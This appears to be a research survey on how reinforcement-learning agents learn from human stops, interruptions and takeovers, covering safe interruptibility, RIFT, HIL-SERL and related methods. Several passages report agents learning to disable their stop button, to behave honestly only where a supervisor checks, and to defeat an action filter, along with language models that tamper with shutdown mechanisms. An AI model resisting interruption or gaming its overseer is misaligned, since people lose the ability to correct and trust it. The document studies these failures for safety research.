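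Suppose the sorting arm's prior policy sends 50 per cent of parcels to the red bin, 10 per cent to the green and 40 per cent to the blue. With a very small ω, the arm stops using the red bin and keeps the other two in their old proportions, so 20 per cent of parcels go to the green bin and 80 per cent to the blue. The stops rule out the red bin, but the preference for blue over green comes from the prior policy. If ω is too large, the arm keeps using the red bin. With ω = 1, it would still send 27 per cent of parcels there.

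For any ω above zero, the best policy under this objective has a lower intervention rate than the prior policy, unless the prior policy's rate is already as low as possible. Keeping the prior policy incurs no divergence penalty, so any change must reduce interventions enough to outweigh the penalty it incurs. This does not guarantee that the new policy performs better on the task.

Performance depends partly on where the stops fall. Pronovost and colleagues showed that a small update brings the policy closer to an expert's if:

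Σ_{s,a} φ(s, a) × ( d_agent(s, a) − d_expert(s, a) ) > 0

This holds when people mainly stop the agent for things it does more often than an expert would. A person can therefore help by stopping the agent whenever it does something a competent person would not do, even if the agent is in no danger.

RIFT optimises the objective using an existing technique, residual Q-learning. The algorithm treats the prior policy as the best one for some unknown reward, and learns only how the stops change the Q-values. It does not require the original reward, so the prior policy can come from a system that only imitated demonstrations, as *Residual Policy Gradient* (2025) points out. *MEReQ* (2024) had already used the technique to adapt a prior policy to a person's preferences, by inferring an additional reward from the person's interventions.

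RIFT also has to count the value of the next state after a stop, even though the stop ends the run. When Pronovost and colleagues ended episodes at each stop and set the penalty to zero, the lander should have kept its prior policy, but it learned to avoid stops and its success rate collapsed. The loss of all later rewards outweighed the pull of the prior policy. RIFT's target after a stop is therefore −1 + γV(s′) instead of −1 alone, where V(s′) is the estimated value of the next state.

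Under the supervisor that kept the other landers in the air, the RIFT agents learned to land. In further tests, Pronovost and colleagues varied how far an action's Q-value had to fall below that of the best action before the supervisor stopped it. For the lander, the margins were 5, 3 and 1, from most lenient to strictest. With a prior policy that landed about half the time, RIFT consistently improved on that policy, while RLIF needed a strict supervisor to do well. RIFT also outperformed RLIF in *Half Cheetah* and in *Bipedal Walker*, a two-legged walking task. The gap was widest when the supervisor was lenient and the prior policy was good.

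The weight ω did not need careful tuning. Values spanning one or two powers of ten gave nearly the best results, and the best value was smaller for stricter supervisors.

An agent with a prior policy can still fail if its supervisor is too lenient. When the supervisor's rule covered only the horizontal direction, some RIFT agents crashed into the ground, which the rule did nothing to prevent. But the agents could also learn new behavior. In one experiment, the supervisor's rule was so strict about vertical speed that it would have stopped even the expert. The RIFT agents learned to approach the ground very slowly, and some circled back for a second attempt when the first one failed, which neither the expert nor the prior policy had done.

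### Late, missed and mistaken stops

Pronovost and colleagues simulated human reaction time by delaying each stop by a fixed number of steps. If the run ended during the delay, the stop was applied to its last step, so a bad descent that still ended in a landing could lead to a penalty for the landing itself. They also tested supervisors who missed stops or stopped the agent for no reason. The table gives the lander's success rates in per cent.

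| Supervisor's behaviour | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
| Stops at once | 62 | 99 |
| Stops 8 steps late | 27 | 100 |
| Stops 16 steps late | 39 | 99 |
| Stops 32 steps late | 1 | 99 |
| Stops 64 steps late | 2 | 99 |
| Misses a needed stop with 80 per cent probability at each step | 31 | 99 |
| Misses a needed stop with 99 per cent probability at each step | 20 | 95 |
| Makes a false stop in about 80 per cent of runs | 47 | 92 |
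| Makes a false stop in about 99 per cent of runs | 59 | 61 |

Most of the RLIF figures are uncertain by 15 to 25 points in either direction, so the smaller differences between rows mean little, but the collapse at a 32-step delay is clear. With a delay that long, the penalty usually falls on actions unrelated to the mistake, and an RLIF agent has no other information about the task.

Missed stops did much less harm to RIFT than false ones. If the supervisor misses 80 per cent of the stops it should make, the average penalty for a bad action shrinks from −1 to −0.2, but it still applies to the action that should be penalised. A false stop ends the run, so the agent never sees what would have come next. When false stops ended nearly every run, RIFT lost its advantage.

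Human delays vary, which makes them harder to correct for. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GAINS*, asked two operators to watch 100 videos of robots failing at tasks and mark when they would intervene. The operators watched each video five times. More than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings. For one operator, 13 per cent differed by more than 3.3 seconds. Luo and colleagues' robot received ten commands a second, so 3.3 seconds would be 33 steps, in episodes of at most 50.

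RLIF performed poorly when Zhang and colleagues tested it on a real robot that had to insert a USB plug. They suspect that interventions came late or at the wrong moment because the operator could not see the plug well and the task required great precision.

### Programmed supervisors and real people

Pronovost and colleagues tested RIFT only with programmed supervisors, which let them control exactly how strict the supervision was. In their main experiments, as in those of Luo and colleagues, the program intervened when the agent's action was worse than a reference action by more than a set margin. *Q-OIL* compared this kind of rule with data from eight people who supervised simulated robots. Only 11 per cent of the interventions the rule predicted matched real ones, against 8 per cent for random guesses. A rule based on stalled progress reached 17.5 per cent, and it predicted 61 per cent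 of the real interventions, compared with 45 per cent for the rule based on single actions.

The same study had four other people supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks. RLIF failed to learn either task within the limits of 8,000 and 12,000 steps. Its results with programmed supervisors probably overstate what it can learn from ordinary users, although the groups were small and RLIF might have succeeded with more training. RIFT tolerated delayed and missed stops, which is encouraging, but its tests did not include a supervisor who responds to stalled progress.

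The amount of supervision is another obstacle. Pronovost and colleagues generally trained their agents for 2.5 million steps. At ten steps a second, a person would have to watch for about 69 hours without a break. A program can do this easily, but human supervision would require a method that learns from far fewer steps.

### Where the missing information comes from

RIFT improves on RLIF only if the prior policy contains information about the task that the stops do not. A prior policy that chooses every action with equal probability contains none, and with such a policy RIFT's objective reduces to RLIF's. Pronovost and colleagues also trained a prior policy from scratch using only the penalty for interventions. It landed successfully nearly half the time, about as often as the prior policy in their main comparison, but RIFT barely improved it. The policy had already learned what it could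 from the stops, so keeping the agent close to it added nothing.

A reward for completing the task can fill the same gap, because an agent that merely avoids interventions misses that reward. Zhang and colleagues give the robot +10 for success and −1 for the step before an intervention, and *Res-HIL* also combines its penalties with a reward for success. To cope with inconsistent timing, Zhang and colleagues' method estimates the whole range of returns an action might lead to, not just the average. It then considers several actions and picks the one whose poorer outcomes are the least bad.

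On a simulated task of arranging boxes, this method succeeded 94 per cent of the time, a 44 per cent improvement over RLIF. People decided when to intervene, but trained policies carried out the corrections, so the test included human timing but not clumsy human control. On the real robot, where people also made the corrections, the method succeeded more than 90 per cent of the time after 35 to 60 minutes of training on each of two tasks, including inserting the USB plug.

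Stops alone can teach a task if the person consistently stops everything except good behaviour. A more lenient person can still improve an agent that already has a useful prior policy or a reward for success. The agent gives up the behaviour that the person stops, and the prior policy or reward largely determines what it does instead.

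## Interruptions the agent should not learn from

Stopping an agent can also change its behaviour in ways nobody wants. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) describes a warehouse robot that can either sort boxes indoors or go outside and carry boxes in. Sorting earns a reward of 0.6, and carrying earns 1 because it is more important. But it rains half the time, and when it does, a person has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, so the robot earns nothing. This lowers the average reward for carrying to 0.5, so the robot learns to stay indoors and sort.

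The person attached no penalty to the shutdown and did not object to the robot going outside, but the lost reward was enough to teach the robot the wrong lesson. A robot with more options might learn something worse, such as how to disable the stop button. Orseau and Armstrong therefore aim for the opposite of a stop that carries a penalty. They want the agent to keep learning its task as if nobody would ever interrupt it again, so that it neither avoids interruptions nor seeks them.

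### Moving the interruption inside the agent

In the warehouse, the robot goes out to fetch a box and ends up indoors without it, so the shutdown looks to the robot like part of the task. Orseau and Armstrong propose that the interruption change the agent's actions instead. Software in the robot temporarily replaces its policy with another, and the resulting experience looks as if the robot had chosen those actions itself.

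Their scheme has three parts. The initiation function, I, is a number between 0 and 1 that expresses whether the current situation calls for an interruption, for example because an operator has sent a signal or the robot is at the edge of a cliff. The interruption policy, π_INT, chooses the actions during the interruption, such as backing away from the edge or stopping all movement. The third part, θ_t, limits the probability that an interruption takes effect at step t. The probability that the agent takes action a in state s is then:

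θ_t × I(s) × π_INT(a | s) + (1 − θ_t × I(s)) × π(a | s)

Here π is the agent's own policy. If an operator's signal sets I to 1 while θ_t is 0.9, the agent follows the interruption policy nine times out of ten and its own policy otherwise. The formula describes how reliably the agent responds to the signal, not how often the operator sends it.

An agent is safely interruptible if, for any initiation function and any interruption policy, some schedule raises θ_t to 1 while the agent's own policy becomes as good as the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Orseau and Armstrong compare the two policies starting from the situations the interrupted agent reaches. In a weaker version, the gap between the policies only has to disappear on average over time.

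### One rainy trip under two update rules

Q-learning is safely interruptible under this scheme, but Sarsa is not. To see why, suppose that in a simplified version of the warehouse, each sorting job or trip outside is one episode, the discount factor is 0.9 and the learning rate is 0.5. Once outside, the robot can carry a box in for a reward of 1 or return empty-handed for 0. It correctly estimates the value of going out as 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 and the value of sorting as 0.6.

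The robot goes out, it starts to rain, and the interruption policy makes the robot return empty-handed. The two rules update the value of going out as follows:

Q-learning: 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 1 − 0.9) = 0.9

Sarsa: 0.9 + 0.5 × (0 + 0.9 × 0 − 0.9) = 0.45

Q-learning's target uses the best action available outside, which is still to carry a box, so the estimate does not change. Sarsa's target uses the action the robot took next, which was to go back inside because it was interrupted, so a single rainy trip makes going out look worse than sorting.

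Both rules treat the robot's return the same way. The robot came back with nothing and earned nothing, which confirms the existing estimate of 0 for returning empty-handed. The estimate for carrying a box stays at 1 because the robot did not carry one.

Orseau and Armstrong fix Sarsa with a small change and call the result Safe Sarsa. Its update target uses an action drawn from the agent's own policy, even if an interruption prevented the agent from taking that action. In the example, the robot would normally carry a box under its own policy, so the value of going out would stay at 0.9.

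The result depends on what the software records. If it had recorded that the agent tried to carry a box and earned nothing, Q-learning would have lowered the value of carrying from 1 to 0.5. On the next trip, the value of going out would have started to fall as well.

*AI Safety Gridworlds* (Leike, Martic and colleagues, 2017) tested whether agents learn to avoid being interrupted. The agent earned 50 points for reaching a goal and lost 1 point per step. On the way it had to cross a square that, half the time, held it in place until the episode ended. It could disable the interruption by taking a detour over a button. A2C, an on-policy actor-critic algorithm, learned to use the button. Rainbow, an off-policy algorithm based on Q-learning, ignored the interruptions, but only after the researchers changed it to learn from the action carried out instead of the action it had proposed.

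A Q-learning agent can learn to resist interruptions if they reduce its reward. In Riedl and Harrison's *Enter the Matrix* (2017), an agent on a grid earned 10 points for each step it spent on a work square and lost 1 point for each step elsewhere. A simulated person regularly pressed a button that took control of the agent and moved it away from its work. An agent that faced these interruptions during training learned to walk to the button, disable it and go back to work, and scored 9,945 of a possible 9,967 points. An agent trained without interruptions left the button alone when they began and scored 5,655.

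### When avoiding interruptions pays

Orseau and Armstrong use an environment with two states and a discount factor of 0.5 to prove that Sarsa is not safely interruptible. In the first state, action b earns 0.9 and keeps the agent where it is, while action a earns 1 and leads to the second state. In the second state, action a also earns 1, but an interruption forces the agent to take b, which earns 0.

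Without interruptions, the agent does best by always taking a, which is worth 1 / (1 − 0.5) = 2. Now suppose an interruption takes effect at least half the time in the second state. Always choosing a is then worth at most:

1 + 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 2 = 1.75

This is an upper limit because it counts only the first possible interruption and assumes full rewards afterwards. Staying in the first state and taking b is worth 0.9 / (1 − 0.5) = 1.8.

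An agent that takes interruptions into account, such as Sarsa, therefore learns to choose b, so it never enters the second state and is never interrupted. However long it trains, its policy remains 0.2 below the best policy for the uninterrupted task. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa learn to choose a, and collect at most 1.75 for as long as interruptions continue at that rate. A safely interruptible agent can therefore earn less reward than one that learns to avoid interruptions.

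### What the guarantee assumes

Orseau and Armstrong assume that the reward function is already correct for the task. If the reward is wrong, a safely interruptible agent learns the best policy for that wrong reward. It stays easy to interrupt but goes back to the harmful behaviour whenever nobody is interrupting it.

The guarantee also depends on continued exploration, which would stop in any state where an interruption always took effect, so θ_t starts below 1 and rises slowly. One schedule that satisfies the proof is θ_t = 1 − c / log t, where c is a constant between 0 and 1. With c = 1, a press of the button would still fail about 7 per cent of the time after a million steps, and the failure rate would not drop to 1 per cent until about 10^43 steps. Another schedule replaces log t with the square root of the number of visits to the state, and its failure rate drops to 1 per cent after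 10,000 visits.

Either schedule is a problem for an emergency stop, which should work the first time. A smaller c makes the button reliable sooner but allows less exploration. Riedl and Harrison object that designers must find a suitable schedule by experiment. El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues (2017) reply to a similar concern in *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. They say that such slow schedules are meant for the worst case, in which an operator tries to interrupt at every step, and that faster ones may work in practice. A designer could also make the button fully reliable from the start and give up the guarantee. Q-learning would still not count the interruptions against the agent's earlier actions, but it might never discover the best action in states where people always interrupt.

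In *Virtuously Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Åslund, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2018) question two further assumptions: that the agent perceives its state correctly, and that people can interrupt it in every state. In their example, an attack makes a dangerous state look like a safe one. The agent takes the action that would be best in the safe state and gets stuck in the dangerous one, where it keeps losing reward and nobody can interrupt it. If it had kept taking occasional random actions, it would eventually have escaped, but it would also sometimes have departed from the best policy when nothing was wrong.

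The proofs for Q-learning and Safe Sarsa cover agents that store their estimates in a table and can reach any state from any other. El Mhamdi and colleagues expect that a neural network might overfit to the states that interruptions push the agent into. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether methods that search directly for a good policy can easily be made safely interruptible.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" proves the weaker version of safe interruptibility for an idealised agent that learns to act well in any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. No one could build this agent, because it would require unlimited computation. It is still a counterexample to the claim that a sufficiently capable reward-maximising agent must resist shutdown, although the proof applies only to agents that learn this way.

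Planned interruptions need a different solution, because a robot that acts as if nobody will interrupt it has no reason to prepare for them. If an operator switches a robot off for an hour at 2 a.m. every night, the robot should not resist, but it should finish or secure its work beforehand.

### Which algorithms work around an interruption

Whether an algorithm is safely interruptible depends on the objective it ends up satisfying when the environment receives a different action from the one the agent chose. Langlois and Everitt showed that being off-policy is not the deciding factor, since Safe Sarsa is on-policy and ignores interruptions just as off-policy Q-learning does.

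Q-learning and Safe Sarsa, which Langlois and Everitt call Virtual Sarsa, learn the best policy for a world where nobody changes the agent's actions. Ordinary Sarsa accounts for changes to its later actions but not to its current one, so it may avoid places where people interrupt it. Evolution strategies try many policies and favour those with the highest total reward, so they can find any policy that loses less reward to interruptions, including one that looks harmless to the supervisor.

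Langlois and Everitt compared these algorithms in a small test in which the agent chose between a real job and a simulation of it. In the real job, the reward was 2 for doing the work as intended and 3 for exploiting a flaw in the reward function. The corresponding rewards in the simulation were 0 and 1. If the agent entered the real job, a supervisor first ran its policy in the simulation. If the policy exploited the flaw there, the supervisor forced the agent to abort the real job, and the agent lost 3 points. One time in ten, the agent got the option it had not chosen.

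The table shows the policies the algorithms learned, with the average reward that follows from these payments.

| Algorithm | Choice | In the simulation | In the real job | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning and Safe Sarsa | Real job | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | −2.6 |
| Sarsa | Simulation | Exploits the flaw | Tries to exploit the flaw | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | Real job | Works honestly | Exploits the flaw | 2.7 |

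Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. An agent that chose the real job and always worked honestly would average 1.8. Q-learning did far worse because it kept trying to exploit the flaw even though the supervisor caught it every time. Langlois and Everitt say this result is arguably better because it makes the flaw obvious to the supervisor. The policy that evolution strategies found earned the most by behaving well only where the supervisor was checking.

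An agent that ignores changes to its actions can also fail to protect itself. In another grid, drinking a flask of whisky earned a small reward but made most of the agent's later moves random. Q-learning and Safe Sarsa drank it, while Sarsa and evolution strategies avoided it but disabled the off switch in a version of Leike and colleagues' test. No algorithm got both right, because each either took changed actions into account in both tests or ignored them in both.

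The designer can resolve this by recording the whisky's effects and interruptions differently. If the software records the move the drunk agent proposed and where it ended up, Q-learning treats the randomness as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. Q-learning continues to ignore the off switch as long as the software records the actions carried out during an interruption. This works only when the change depends on what the agent would do in its current state, so it does not work if a supervisor looks at the agent's policy in other situations, as in the simulation test.

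### Several agents

When there are several agents, interrupting one can affect the others. El Mhamdi and colleagues describe two self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for arriving quickly and lose some for driving too close to the car in front. Adam often takes control to brake, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car can therefore gain by following too closely, because the penalty is smaller than the reward it would lose if Adam braked. Adam may then be too afraid to brake even when snow makes it necessary.

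A simple game shows why agents that are safely interruptible alone can fail to be so together. Two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn 1 if their choices match. Interrupting the first agent makes it play 0, and interrupting the second makes it play 1. Suppose the second agent prefers 1 but chooses at random 10 per cent of the time. When the first agent plays 0, the choices match 5 per cent of the time. If interruptions of the second agent take effect 90 per cent of the time, this drops to 0.5 per cent. The first agent's update rule has not changed, but the rewards it learns from depend on how often the second agent is interrupted.

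The best policy for one agent in a group depends on the others, so El Mhamdi and colleagues use a different definition of "unaffected by interruptions" for groups. It requires that interruptions leave room for exploration and do not change what an agent learns from a given situation and set of actions. They proved that Q-learning meets this definition, given enough exploration, if each agent can see what the others do and so can learn a value for every combination of actions.

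Agents that see only their own actions need a signal at the end of each step showing whether any agent was interrupted. If one was, the algorithm discards that step. In El Mhamdi and colleagues' model, this keeps interruptions from affecting what each agent learns.

### The conflict between stopping and teaching

A safe interruption must not change the agent's preferences, so it cannot serve as a correction, which has to change them. At the junction, the robot prefers to go forward and the person wants it to turn right. If a safe interruption makes the robot wait, Q-learning updates its estimate for waiting and leaves the estimate for going forward at 5. The robot will therefore try to go forward each time it returns to the junction, however often the person stops it.

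Attaching a penalty solves this but gives the robot a reason to avoid being stopped. In the analysis by Pronovost and colleagues, the probability of a stop, φ, would be zero in any state where the button no longer works, whatever the agent does there. A policy that breaks the button without being stopped first would have the same intervention rate as one that behaves perfectly, so the agent could not learn from the stops to prefer good behaviour.

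The agents in Pronovost and colleagues' simulations had no button they could break. But Langlois and Everitt point out that in Saunders and colleagues' Atari experiments, an agent learned to produce inputs that defeated the program filtering its actions. Some current language models also tamper with a shutdown mechanism to finish a task, according to research cited in *ShutdownMod* (2026).

Penalizing an agent for disabling its stop button may not prevent it from doing so, because a large enough reward for the task could outweigh any finite penalty. *The Law of Stop* (2026) reports a proof by Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary scale of rewards can express a rule that an agent must never disobey a shutdown command. Under such a rule, the stop command would need absolute priority over every other goal.

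The conflict is limited because a safe interruption can still give the agent useful experience. If the interruption policy turns the robot right at the junction, a Q-learning agent still learns from the successful trip. The person can therefore show the agent a rewarding action without giving it a reason to avoid them, but they cannot convey that they dislike an action the reward function favours.

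### Separate channels

One solution is to give the person separate controls for stopping and correcting the agent. The stop control would switch the agent to the interruption policy, and the software would record each action carried out, along with its usual reward. The correction control would add a penalty to the action the agent had proposed. Q-learning could use both kinds of record if the software labels each intervention correctly.

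Kendall and colleagues' self-driving car already had a simple version of this, an "undo" command that discarded episodes the safety driver had interrupted for reasons unrelated to the car's driving. But Orseau and Armstrong warn that removing interrupted histories can bias what an agent learns. Suppose a short cut leads to a dangerous skid on one trip in ten, and the driver undoes every trip with a skid. The remaining data would contain only the good trips, so the short cut would look safe. El Mhamdi and colleagues avoid this problem in their model because the interruption depends on the situation before the agent acts, not on how the action turns out. They also discard only the interrupted steps, not whole episodes.

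Giving an agent separate stop and correction controls does not remove its incentive to avoid correction. An agent that loses reward whenever someone presses the correction control may learn to keep people away from that control, and therefore from the stop control as well. The designer therefore has to put the controls where the agent cannot affect them or the person using them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that developers build shutdown and override mechanisms outside an agent's reasoning loop and provide separate means of redirecting the agent mid-task without ending the task.

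Another approach is to compensate the agent for the reward it loses during an interruption. Riedl and Harrison doubt that this would work in general, because the designer would have to calculate the right amount and apply it to the right states. The agent still gains by disabling the button if the compensation is too small, and the compensation itself distorts the agent's behaviour if it is too large.

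One proposal is to hide the interruption inside a simulation. When someone presses a button to interrupt the agent, it starts to receive sensor data from a virtual copy of its workplace, and its commands move a virtual body. It keeps earning reward there while a person controls the real machine. When the person releases the button, a copy of the agent that does not learn drives the machine back to work. The learning agent is reconnected to the real machine only when the machine reaches a state with the highest reward the agent has ever experienced.

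On Riedl and Harrison's grid, this agent registered the full 9,967 points and did not learn to disable the button, even though the machine spent 263 steps away from its work or on its way back. When they removed the return phase, the agent learned to disable the button every time in one layout of the grid. The method requires a simulation that the agent cannot distinguish from reality, which is easy to build for a grid but much harder for a street. It also fails if the agent can inspect and change the software that switches it between simulation and reality.

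With two controls, the person also has to choose the right one, possibly in an emergency. If they use the stop control to express disapproval, the agent will do the same thing again. The warehouse robot will learn to stay indoors if the person uses the correction control because it has started to rain.

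## Taking over the controls during training

A person with a joystick can show the delivery robot the right turn they want, which they can't do with a stop or a penalty. The person takes control at the junction and steers right, and the robot learns from the result. Suppose, as before, that turning right earns 6 and completes the trip, and that the learning rate is 0.5. The robot's estimate for turning right rises from 1 to 3.5 after the first takeover, to 4.75 after the second and to about 5.4 after the third. This exceeds its estimate of 5 for going forward, so the robot then turns right without help.

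Unlike stops, takeovers work regardless of how the robot already ranks turning right. If the estimate for turning right had started at −1, three takeovers would still have been enough, raising it to 2.5, then 4.25, then 5.125.

If a learner can use takeovers, a person can therefore do more than discourage one action in one state, contrary to the strong form of the sceptical claim. However, as with a suggested action, the agent keeps what it learns from a takeover only if the reward favours it. Some algorithms avoid this limit by treating the takeover itself as evidence of what the person wants.

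### From the joystick to the learner

*Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system in which a person trains a robot arm by taking over from it. HIL-SERL learns from what the person does after intervening and attaches no penalty to the intervention, whereas RLIF, also led by Jianlan Luo, learns from the timing of interventions.

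Before a run, the operator steers the arm by hand to collect about 200 examples of success and 1,000 of anything else, which takes around five minutes. A classifier trained on these examples then supplies the reward, which is 1 when the task looks complete and 0 otherwise. The operator also records 20 to 30 full demonstrations.

The robot then starts to practise while the operator watches, holding a SpaceMouse, a controller that responds to pushes and twists in any direction. When the arm gets stuck or heads towards a position it cannot recover from, the operator moves the SpaceMouse, and its commands replace the policy's. The software records the state, the action carried out, the reward and the next state at every step, in the same format whoever is in control.

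These records go into two stores, called replay buffers. One holds everything that happens during training, and the other holds the demonstrations and a second copy of each takeover step. The learner draws half of every training batch from each buffer, so human actions make up a larger share of the batches than of the recorded experience. If the general buffer holds 10,000 steps and the demonstration buffer holds 3,000, the learner draws any given takeover step about four times as often as any given step the robot chose itself.

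The learner can also draw the same step more than once. At the junction, drawing one recorded right turn three times would raise its estimate to 5.4, just as three separate takeovers did.

Without this balancing, a learner can fail to pick up rarely demonstrated actions because its own experience makes up most of the data. *Learning from Active Human Involvement through Proxy Value Propagation* (Peng, Mo and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated car that sometimes failed to accelerate at the start of a drive, even though the person had shown it how several times. The manoeuvre was so short that it made up only a tiny part of the data. In one driving simulator, the paper's method succeeded 73 per cent of the time with balanced sampling and 33 per cent without it.

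### Why off-policy learners can use the data

HIL-SERL is off-policy. Like Safe Sarsa, it computes its target with an action from the robot's own policy, even if the person was still steering. The estimated value of an action depends on what followed it, so the algorithm does not need the probability that the person would choose that action.

An on-policy policy-gradient method does need to know. It makes an action more probable if the result was better than expected, and it relies on each action appearing in the data as often as the current policy would choose it. A takeover breaks this link. The standard correction multiplies each update by a weight:

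w = π(a | s) / μ(a | s)

Here π(a | s) is the probability that the agent's policy would choose the action, and μ(a | s) is the probability that the person would. If the robot's policy turns right 5 per cent of the time, the weight is 0.05 if the person was certain to turn right, but 0.1 if the person would have done so only half the time. The software observes only a single right turn, so it cannot determine which weight is correct.

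Even with the correct weight, the robot would learn almost nothing from the takeover, because the weight is smallest for actions the robot would rarely try by itself. The weights multiply over a sequence of actions, so ten steps at 0.05 each would leave a weight of about one in ten trillion. A designer can avoid the problem by adding a separate objective that makes the policy imitate the person, but the policy then learns from the takeover through imitation rather than through the on-policy update.

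For off-policy learning, Luo and colleagues advise operators against repeated long interventions that end in success, because these inflate the value estimates early in training and can make learning unstable. The data then include successes from positions where the robot's own policy would still fail. They found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore.

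### Copying, evaluating and labelling the correction

The simplest way to use a takeover is to train the policy to copy the person's actions. DAgger, an earlier imitation method, has an expert name the correct action for situations the learner gets into, without being fully in control of the machine. Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) argue in *HG-DAgger* that this can reduce safety and that human experts are likely to give worse answers, since they perceive a lag between their commands and the machine's response. In HG-DAgger, the person decides when to take over and has full control until they hand it back. The policy then learns to copy what they did. This worked better than DAgger and plain imitation of demonstrations on a simulated and a real driving task.

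HIL-SERL treats a human's correction like any other experience and learns its value from the result, so it can learn that a correction was poor or that a better one exists. HG-DAgger cannot learn this because it has no reward.

Peng and colleagues' method, proxy value propagation, also works without a reward, but it learns from the action the person overrode as well as the one they took. It trains the Q-values to minimise this error at every takeover step:

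( Q(s, a_human) − 1 )² + ( Q(s, a_agent) + 1 )²

The error is zero when the human action has a value of 1 and the overridden action has a value of −1. Suppose the delivery robot's estimates on this scale are 0.5 for forward, 0.4 for left and 0.1 for right. If a person overrides forward with right, and the update moves both estimates halfway to their targets, forward drops to −0.25 and right rises to 0.55. The robot will turn right on its next visit because that action now has the highest estimate.

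The labels cover only the states where the person intervened. An ordinary Q-learning update with the reward left out spreads their effect to other states by moving each action's value towards γ times the best value in the next state. Approaching the junction would therefore gain value from the right turn the person demonstrated there. When Peng and colleagues removed this update, success in their main driving test fell from 86 to 22 per cent.

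If human actions earn a reward of +1 and overridden actions earn −1, only the +1 can be used. An overridden action never reaches the environment, so there is no next state from which to compute its target. When Peng and colleagues tried this, the agent learned to behave badly all the time so that the person would keep taking over. The penalties in the previous section caused the opposite problem by giving an agent a reason to avoid its supervisor.

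| Method | The person's right turn | The overridden forward move | Task reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HG-DAgger | The policy copies it | Unused | None |
| HIL-SERL | The learner estimates its value from the result | Unused | Required |
| Proxy value propagation | The learner moves its value towards 1 | The learner moves its value towards −1 | None |

The choice of method matters most when the person and the reward disagree. If the right turn earns less than going forward, HIL-SERL eventually goes forward, while the other two methods turn right. Overriding a badly designed reward therefore requires a method that learns from the person's choice. HIL-SERL is better for someone who steers clumsily, if the reward is correct.

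In Peng and colleagues' main test, a person with a keyboard supervised a simulated car in heavy traffic for 40,000 steps and controlled it for 37 per cent of them. The trained car reached its destination on 86 per cent of test drives, compared with 4.5 per cent for HG-DAgger and 46.5 per cent for the best rival method that used takeovers. A standard algorithm with access to the reward reached 70 per cent after a million steps. Its cars crashed about 1,740 times during training, compared with 77 crashes under human supervision. Peng and colleagues repeated the rival human-guided methods fewer times because of the labour involved, so the exact gaps are uncertain. In the video game *Grand Theft Auto V*, their method learned a driving task in 16 minutes, with the person in control for 1,200 of 20,000 steps.

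### Twelve tasks on real robots

HIL-SERL provides the strongest evidence that takeovers can shape a policy during learning. Luo and colleagues trained one or two robot arms on each of the tasks below and tested every policy 100 times without human help. Except in the last two rows, the imitation column shows results for HG-DAgger with the same number of training episodes and a similar number of interventions.

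| Task | Training time (hours) | Imitation success (%) | HIL-SERL success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inserting a memory card | 1.5 | 29 | 100 |
| Fitting a solid-state drive | 1 | 79 | 100 |
| Picking up and inserting a USB plug | 2.5 | 26 | 100 |
| Clipping a cable into place | 1.25 | 95 | 100 |
| IKEA shelf, first side panel | 2 | 77 | 100 |
| IKEA shelf, second side panel | 1.75 | 79 | 100 |
| IKEA shelf, top panel | 1 | 35 | 100 |
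| Assembling a car dashboard | 2 | 41 | 100 |
| Handing an object from arm to arm | 2.5 | 79 | 100 |
| Fitting a timing belt | 6 | 2 | 100 |
| Whipping a block out of a Jenga tower | 1.25 | 8 | 100 |
| Flipping an object in a pan | 1 | 46 | 100 |

The robots also became faster than robots trained to imitate people, averaging 5.4 seconds per task instead of 9.6. Discounting makes an earlier success worth more, so the algorithm keeps shortening the route the person showed it.

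To test how much the takeovers contributed, Luo and colleagues removed them and supplied 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. Success fell to 48 per cent for the memory card and to zero for the dashboard. Without demonstrations or takeovers, the robot failed at both tasks every time. With demonstrations alone, it still flipped the object every time, so not every task needs takeovers.

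Other laboratories have not matched the perfect scores. In Deng and colleagues' comparison with their own UniIntervene, HIL-SERL inserted a memory card successfully in 85 per cent of 20 trials. *OHP-RL* (Mo, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that HIL-SERL succeeded 98 per cent of the time at pressing a bell, 36 per cent at pushing a ball and 16 per cent at moving a sandbag. Both groups were testing rival methods with their own operators and equipment, and the ball and sandbag tasks may be harder. Still, the perfect scores are better evidence of what takeovers can achieve under good conditions than of what most users should expect.

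### How good the corrections are

*Q-OIL* also examined how well its eight participants, who had experience operating robots remotely, corrected the robot. Each supervised three simulated tasks while the robot learned with HIL-SERL's method, and together they produced about 40,000 steps of corrections. The researchers scored each action with Q-values from a separate, fully trained policy. The human action scored higher than the robot's in 51.8 to 69.9 per cent of corrections, compared with the 50 per cent expected from choosing between the two at random.

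Longer stretches of control had similar faults. In 30 per cent of takeovers, the robot ended up further from completing the task than when the person stepped in. The study also estimated that if the best available action left 20 steps to go, the average correction left about 63, and the average action in a full demonstration about 38. People seem to perform worse when they take over in an awkward position than when they start the task themselves.

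Some of these corrections may have deserved higher scores. The people and the trained policies sometimes solved a task differently, for example by grasping an object from opposite sides. A scoring policy that usually grasps from the left will give a lower score to the start of a good grasp from the right.

*Q-OIL* treats a takeover as a hint about where to explore. It adds a small bonus to the value of each human action, which encourages the robot to try similar ones. With a single set of Q-values, the bonus would also raise the value of the earlier mistakes that made the person step in. The method therefore keeps two sets, one with the bonus and one without, and computes every target from the set without it. As takeovers become rarer, the bonus applies to less of the data and has less influence.

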